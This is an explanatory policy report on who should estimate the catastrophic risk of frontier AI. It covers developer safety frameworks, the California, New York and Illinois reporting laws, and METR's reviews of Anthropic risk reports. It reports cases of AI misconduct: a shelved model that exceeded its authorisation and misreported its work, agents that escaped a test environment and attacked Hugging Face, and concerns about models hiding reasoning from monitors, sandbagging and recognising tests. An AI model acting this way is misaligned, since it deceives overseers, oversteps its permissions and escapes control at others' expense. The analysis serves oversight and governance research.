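# Who should estimate the catastrophic risk of frontier AI: developers, governments or independent bodies

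## How a risk estimate decides whether a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers train these models. Before releasing a new model, a developer has to judge whether it could cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. Examples include a biological weapons attack, the sabotage of a power grid, or an AI system that escapes the control of the people running it. A model's catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on that scale. Several US laws and bills set the threshold at around 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

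A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, expressed in numbers or in grades such as "low" and "high". If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the model. The developer usually makes the estimate itself, and it earns money from the model only if the model is released. Legislators, officials and researchers have therefore looked for ways to give some or all of the estimating to others, such as a government agency, a state-licensed private verifier or a panel of experts.

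### What goes into an estimate

Experts estimate risk by using their judgment to combine capability tests, a scenario of harm and an assessment of safeguards. In a capability test, evaluators set the model tasks that a dangerous project would involve, such as breaking into a practice network. A scenario is a causal story that leads from the model to the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta describes the automated takeover of a well-defended company network from start to finish, and that xAI breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the model's abilities from causing harm. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), they include sealed-off environments during research, close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against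 misuse once the public has it.

Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so assessors have to infer it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats this as a measurement problem like the one social scientists face when they infer a prisoner's risk of reoffending from a criminal record. She gives reasons to doubt both the validity of such measurements (whether they track what they are meant to) and their reliability (whether different assessors get the same answer from the same model). Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. A pass shows only that those testers did not succeed with the skill and time they had. After release, users will try inputs that no tester thought of, and they may add software that makes the model more capable or combine several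 models that each looked safe alone.

These doubts matter more than they might seem, because the parts of an estimate are multiplied together. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a developer and an outsider estimate the yearly chance that somebody uses a model to carry out a catastrophic attack.

| Illustrative figures | Developer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 4 |
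| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that the model's help turns failure into success | 1% | 2.5% |
| Chance that a success reaches catastrophic scale | 5% | 10% |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The two estimates differ by no more than a factor of five on any single line, and none of the eight inputs would seem unreasonable, yet the results are a hundredfold apart. In aviation, a long record of accidents would help to show which estimate was nearer the truth. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and nobody wants there to be one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, acknowledges that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm and that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

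People may not be estimating the same event. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of stating a probability. A capability threshold is a level of performance in tests that triggers extra precautions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By this the company means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the label obliged the company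 to add stronger safeguards. The label describes only what the model can do, so somebody still has to judge how often attackers will try to misuse it and how often the safeguards will hold before deciding that the safeguards are strong enough.

### Four powers

Arguments over who should assess AI risk tend to run together four powers that different bodies could hold:

- Producing the estimate, which means running the tests, writing the scenario and arriving at a figure or a grade.
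- Deciding which estimates are admissible. When experts disagree, somebody chooses whose estimates to take into account, and the set that survives is the admissible range.
- Setting the risk limit, the highest estimated risk at which a release is allowed. This is partly a question of values, since it fixes how much danger the public should bear in return for what the model offers.
- Stopping a release when the estimate is above the limit.

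Suppose the developer and the outsider both accept a risk limit of a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, a figure that is illustrative, like the two estimates in the table. If both apply the limit correctly, the developer would release the model because its estimate of 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of the limit, while the outsider would withhold it because their estimate of 1 in 1,000 is ten times the limit.

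Now suppose the law requires every admissible estimate to meet the limit. Only the highest admissible estimate then matters. If the outsider's figure counts, it blocks the release, and a dozen further estimates of 1 in 100,000 would change nothing. If an official rules that the outsider lacks the right qualifications, or used an unsound method, the highest remaining figure is the developer's and the release goes ahead. The official has decided the outcome without testing the model or touching the limit. Under the opposite rule, where a single admissible estimate below the limit is enough, the developer's own figure always suffices unless someone excludes it. Whoever admits estimates controls the release either way. (Some panels pool their members' estimates into one figure, which moves the question to who sits on the panel.)

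Setting the limit affects the decision as much as making the estimate does. If the limit were raised to 1 in 1,000, even the outsider's estimate would pass. The outcome also depends on whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together. Ten models that each carry a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would all meet a per-model limit of 1 in 10,000, but their combined yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000, assuming the risks are independent. A release can also go ahead despite an estimate of 1 in 1,000 if the estimator has no power to stop it and no one is obliged to act on the findings.

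### The default: one company, four powers

Where no law or official intervenes, the developer holds all four powers and exercises them through a safety framework, its published rules for assessing catastrophic risk and deciding what to do about it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decision. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, but the company itself judges what is sufficient. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

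A developer that sets its own limit can also change it. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic, in the May 2025 version of its policy, reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly dangerous model without them. Google DeepMind added a provision on risk relative to competitors in the third version of its framework. Such provisions can make one company's lower standard a reason for another to lower its own. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that a developer that keeps to a fixed threshold while its rivals ignore theirs may fall behind them.

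The same researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. In December 2025 they scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each framework got one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100%, with 50% meaning a moderate treatment with important gaps. The researchers averaged the marks, weighting the criteria by importance, and two colleagues reviewed all the initial scores. Overall results ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

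One criterion, which bears directly on who sets the limit, is whether a developer consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators on how much risk is tolerable. Eleven of the twelve developers scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums, which is a generous reading of consultation. No developer stated its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI described the severity of the harm it wanted to avoid but not the probability it would accept. The limit in the illustration, 1 in 10,000 a year, is more precise than any limit in the twelve documents.

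These scores have limitations. A 0% means that the framework contains nothing on the point, and a company may consult regulators without writing it down. The scores also involve judgment, the benchmark is deliberately demanding for a young industry, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that was scored. Still, harsh marking does not easily explain the finding on consultation. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 5% on the process for setting a tolerance, because even the best frameworks contain almost nothing on it.

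### The conflict of interest

A developer that overestimates the risk delays its own product and may lose customers to a rival. If it underestimates the risk, people outside the company bear most of the harm. This conflict of interest can affect the estimate even if nobody lies. A developer's staff could get from the outsider's column of the table to the developer's by resolving four honest doubts in the company's favor. They could also choose a milder scenario or stop testing a little sooner. Kasirzadeh notes that a company could also argue for a higher death toll as the threshold for "catastrophic", so that its model falls into a lower class of risk.

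A developer's leaders can want to release a model out of sincere belief as well as for profit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's leaders, say that commercial competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. A person who believes this will think that holding a model back has a downside for the world as well as for the company.

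Nobody can say how large the resulting bias is in AI without better estimates to compare with. Similar conflicts of interest have had measurable effects in banking and auditing. Outsiders have interests too. An official who gains nothing from a release but would be blamed for a disaster has an incentive to overestimate the risk, and if that estimate blocks the release, the public loses the model's benefits.

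### Why developers might keep the estimate

A model's developers know things about it that outside evaluators cannot learn quickly, such as what went into the training data, how earlier versions behaved, and which tests it passed only after several attempts. They also have complete access to the model and can rerun an experiment the same day. Bommasani and colleagues favour independent checks, but they also want policy to build on this industry expertise.

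The advantage is real, but even the best-informed estimator has weak methods. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, describes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexities.

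The need for speed also favours having the developer estimate the risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). An outside body starting from nothing would have had only weeks to assess the new model. Slow reviews can also make users less safe when the new model corrects faults in the old one, because the old one stays in use for longer.

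Reputation and liability also give a developer selfish reasons to get the estimate right. If its model caused a disaster, it would lose customers and staff, and a court might order it to pay for the damage. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when the ratings could affect recruitment or relations with regulators. Both incentives should work fairly well for ordinary harms but are weaker for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and the damage could be far greater.

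The best recent evidence for trusting developers is OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before launch, because of its own test results. OpenAI had meant the model to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report of the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, including "laziness", but had fallen short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users accurately what work it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it would go beyond its original instructions without checking back.

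That deserves some weight, but less as evidence about catastrophic risk, because the faults Jain described concern obedience and honesty, and she spoke of a bar without attaching a probability of disaster to it. One of OpenAI's agents had also gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, and in July its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, so another failure would have been unusually damaging to the company's reputation. We can also learn little about the models a developer releases from one it holds back. To find out whether OpenAI's bar is in the right place, someone would have to examine a model that cleared it, with enough access to dispute the company's assessment.

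In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and backed SB 813, a California bill on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments. It does not argue that developers should do all the risk assessment themselves. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend, under the motto "trust but verify", that the developer supply its knowledge and its assessment and that others check the claims.

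### What makes outside estimates hard

Anyone who takes over part of the estimate faces four difficulties. Expertise is scarce, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to estimate their risk work for the developers. Access depends on the developer's consent unless a law compels it. Even the four research groups that OpenAI admitted to its premises for *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026, work under protocols that the company published. Speed is a problem because a new model can follow the last within weeks, while a careful assessment, an appeal or a rule change may take far longer. The last difficulty is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's judgment bends toward the interests of the companies it regulates. If it bends toward the interests of those in office instead, this is called political capture.

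## State laws that make developers report their own estimates

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the catastrophic risk of frontier AI, and all three leave developers to estimate that risk. Developers must explain how they assess risk, publish a summary of their findings, and report serious incidents to the state. California's law, SB 53, was the first. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators in New York and Illinois copied most of it.

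### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition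 doesn't include a probability, so the developer has to decide how likely a harm must be to count as "material".

Every large developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally evades the company's oversight. The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The statute leaves the content to the developer, so a framework with a very high threshold would comply, provided the developer described the threshold and kept to it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

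A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments for each new model, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The summary is due "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, so outsiders may first see the estimate on the day the public gets the model.

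Different rules cover models that a developer uses only in-house. The developer sends summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessment to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates California's disaster response. The developer sends them every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late amendments.

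A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident qualify:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
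- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The statute also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees who find the same evidence have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from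 the new protections late in the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' view that the late amendments weakened the safeguards they had sought.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the reporting duties, by suing a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum was $10 million before the late amendments. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

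### Which powers move to the state

In the invented example from the earlier table, the developer estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year and the outsider at 1 in 1,000. Under SB 53, the developer summarises its own estimate and releases the model the same day. The state produces no estimate and has no say in which estimates are admissible. A developer that consulted no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that fact.

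The developer also still sets its own risk limit, but the state can now enforce it. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked mainly its reputation, and now it risks a fine. This is the state's main gain. How useful it is depends on how precise the frameworks are, and Stelling and colleagues found no developer that stated its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. A company can hardly breach a limit it never wrote down. Making frameworks enforceable may even encourage vaguer ones, since a company's lawyers will see precise commitments as possible violations.

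The Attorney General's one way to contest an estimate is the statute's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. It would apply to a company that hid a bad test result, but probably not to the developer in the table, whose inputs all looked defensible.

SB 53 contains no power to stop or delay a release. (The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers over similar documents.)

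### From a state board to "trust but verify"

California's legislature had passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and required risk assessments, outside audits and a way to shut models down. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) analysis of SB 53. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) calls it unusual that eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill.

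Newsom vetoed the bill, which also ended the plan for the board. He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state must not wait. But his veto statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025), called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This objection to regulating ahead of the evidence applied to the whole bill, not specifically to the board.

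Newsom then convened the working group that wrote the California report of 2025. The "trust but verify" approach of Bommasani and colleagues addresses the veto fairly directly, because disclosure by developers would supply the evidence needed for firmer rules. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 along these lines, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

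Amendments then removed much of the bill's verification. One version required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the enacted text does not. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Earlier drafts also let the Attorney General update the law's definitions by regulation, whereas the final version has the Department of Technology send the legislature recommendations once a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the final law leaves no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying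 that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The fullest defence of the approach came a year later in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The paper describes an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work and one that waits may leave the public exposed. Reporting laws are meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while the technology develops.

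Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and point out that it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. That is evidence that legislators find the model acceptable, but it does not show that developers' estimates have become more accurate. They say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two needs are most of what "verify" would mean in practice. Singer and colleagues also treat some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

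### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, objecting that the draft would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that developers must now produce the same frameworks and release reports as in California. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is also close to California's text.

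| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| State bodies | OES receives reports; the Attorney General enforces | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports, makes rules and shares enforcement with the Attorney General | The Attorney General alone enforces |
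| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |

New York put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, and that choice may matter more than the state's shorter deadline. The department supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to examining how companies measure their own risks. The new office can write rules, whereas California's OES can do so only on a narrow point about federal incident-reporting standards. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the office will also draw on fees from large developers, so it could hire without competing for general tax revenue. However, the final act dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included.

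Illinois restored the audit by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is a first for a US state. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million and later violations up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

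A compliance audit is narrower than a second opinion on the risk. The auditor can establish whether the developer ran the tests and applied the safeguards described in its framework. But if the framework allows a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000, and the developer followed the required procedure to reach that estimate, an auditor could find full compliance while believing the true risk was 1 in 1,000. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

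### The Hugging Face attack

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards from the models for testing and, in the weeks before the attack, had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The court has yet to rule on the allegations.

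The legislature's findings in SB 53 name AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that prompted the law, but Pho reports that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report. This could happen because, under the law's definitions, an attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage qualifies only if the model deceived its own developer. Deceiving or breaking into another company is not enough. Even when an incident does qualify, the 15 days start only when it is discovered, so timely reporting depends on the developer's monitoring.

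A release report would not have helped either, because OpenAI had not released the models. The relevant document would have been the summary of risks from internal use, which is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI foresaw anything like the attack in its assessments. That check would be an unusually good test of the company's estimates.

The state acted mainly through the Attorney General's general powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53, and the suit seeks an injunction as well as penalties.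 A court could therefore restrict OpenAI's conduct in a way that SB 53 does not provide for, though only after the harm and at the pace of litigation.

The case still offers some support for disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A prosecutor can compare a public claim like this with what happened, and SB 53 requires large developers to make more of them.

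In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The resulting recommendations would take far more power from developers than SB 53 did. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released on 18 November, proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Developers would still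 make estimates, but they would no longer have sole control over the standards or over whether a model keeps running. The proposals would need legislation, and Congress could override state laws on the subject.

### Who would do the checking

At present OES would struggle to judge an estimate that it did not make. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gave the office $618,000 a year and two posts, out of 1,914 in all, for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Those two posts were for setting up the channels through which developers and the public submit reports. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, was to get eight posts and $2.2 million, so most of the proposed staff would enforce the law.

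Reports reach OES through a portal at its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center's staff understand hacking, but the statute also covers other routes to catastrophe. More staff would help, but getting access to evidence is harder. To challenge the developer's figure in the earlier table, an official would have to ask why only 2% of attacks would get past the safeguards, and would then need the red-teaming results or the model itself. SB 53 entitles OES only to a summary. It requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not their summaries of risk from internal use.

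Officials could still notice from the summaries that a company's risk grade stayed the same while its models became much more capable, or that one developer left out a scenario its rivals took seriously. But they would often notice late, because at the pace OpenAI planned for its Astra models, a model can be released and replaced between two quarterly summaries.

Hiring enough experts will also be difficult, and the contributor list of Singer, Ziosi and colleagues gives an idea of how few there are. It includes 18 writers and advisers, six of whom have since taken new posts. Michael Chen, who worked on the report at Oxford, is now at OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from Carnegie to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, moved from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI. Two others joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one joined the Ada Lovelace Institute,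 a research body. Scott Singer, the lead writer, had also worked on the 2025 California report that laid out the approach.

Contributors to a single report on how to check developers now work for the state office that receives the estimates and for two of the companies that send them. These moves are not evidence of anyone's motives, and Chen's move brought knowledge into an office that needed it. The list is also a small sample of people who work largely on policy, so it cannot show how many people are able to test a frontier model.

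## Outside reviewers and auditors invited in by developers

A developer can choose to show outside reviewers far more than any US state law requires it to show officials. It can write a risk report, let a reviewer read the full text and question the staff who produced it, and allow the reviewer to publish an opinion. The reviewer judges the risk estimate, which goes beyond the compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in this way since 2025.

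### The first review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which the company published in October 2025, covers "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's intentions and so contributes to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the risk from the models then in use was very low but not fully negligible. They described the exercise as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on.

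The report covered nine ways a model could cause disaster. In one, a model plants hidden flaws in code to help its successors, and in another it skews decisions inside a major government. The report argued that the risk was low because Claude Opus 4, the main model concerned, was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

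According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a critique of it by another team inside the company, samples of raw data from its alignment tests (which look for signs that a model has aims its developer did not intend), and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests.

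METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not read them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These estimates helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability, but METR could not directly verify them.

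Anthropic cut little from the public version, mainly technical details about training, data filtering and the differences between models. METR read both versions and considered the cuts reasonable. It could also assure the public that Anthropic had marked every cut.

The official review began on 20 August, and METR based its final opinion on a draft it received on 26 October. The models were already in public use, so their release could not depend on the result.

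METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not plan a deception without writing the plan in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, where monitors might notice it. METR replied that hiding a motive might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. This was more likely if training had punished the model for voicing such thoughts, because it might then have learned to leave them out.

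Anthropic first told METR that training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's review helped because Anthropic had not looked hard enough on its own, and an outsider who had not seen its first answer could not have asked such a precise question.

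An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR still thought that Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested, which would undermine the alignment tests that Anthropic relied on heavily. It accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm.

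The agreement is less informative than it looks, because neither side put a number on "very low". In the invented example from the first section, the developer could reasonably describe its estimate of 1 in 100,000 that way, and the outsider could say the same of their estimate of 1 in 1,000. Two organisations that agree on the wording may still disagree about whether a model meets a numerical limit.

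### How the reviews changed in 2026

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic let METR read five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In March, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it called several supporting claims weak without further analysis. METR added that it was more confident because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

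Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed this too, but recommended that readers use its opinion of the original, which assessed the case as Anthropic first made it. Publishing both opinions is a useful habit because readers who see only the corrected argument can't tell how good the developer's unaided reasoning was.

In May METR was harsher about another part of Anthropic's work, the section on automated research and development (R&D) in its February risk report. This section covers the danger that AI speeds up the creation of more powerful AI until people can no longer keep it safe. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on weak survey evidence. METR again published an updated review to go with Anthropic's planned corrections.

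In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's own estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not to a reviewer's objection. These models were newer than the one METR had assessed in March, so the change does not show that METR was wrong then.

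Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the terms of access can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. Its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

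The other review, published on 5 November, drew on much more information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

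The disagreement over the threshold may matter more than the agreement on the grade, because an early warning is useful only while the risk is still low. Anthropic sets this threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company has also updated the threshold since its previous report.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Brinsa reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put the central estimate just under two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording,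 though not false, made the speed-up sound further below two than it was.

Readers could check very little of this themselves. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

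That judgment was uncertain. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an independent expert might have read it differently.

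In 2025 METR had less access than this, and the redactions were small. Deeper access seems to lead to more redaction, since the evidence most useful for judging a developer's progress would often be just as useful to a competitor.

Outside reviews also take time. The November review appeared sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered, by which time Anthropic had released Fable 5.1.

### What developers have promised

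Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, now covers risk reports. The August report records changes to the policy's rules for redacting, governing and reviewing them. Outside review has therefore moved some way from a practice run towards a regular procedure, but Anthropic still writes the policy and changed it more than once in 2026.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun work on these terms. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

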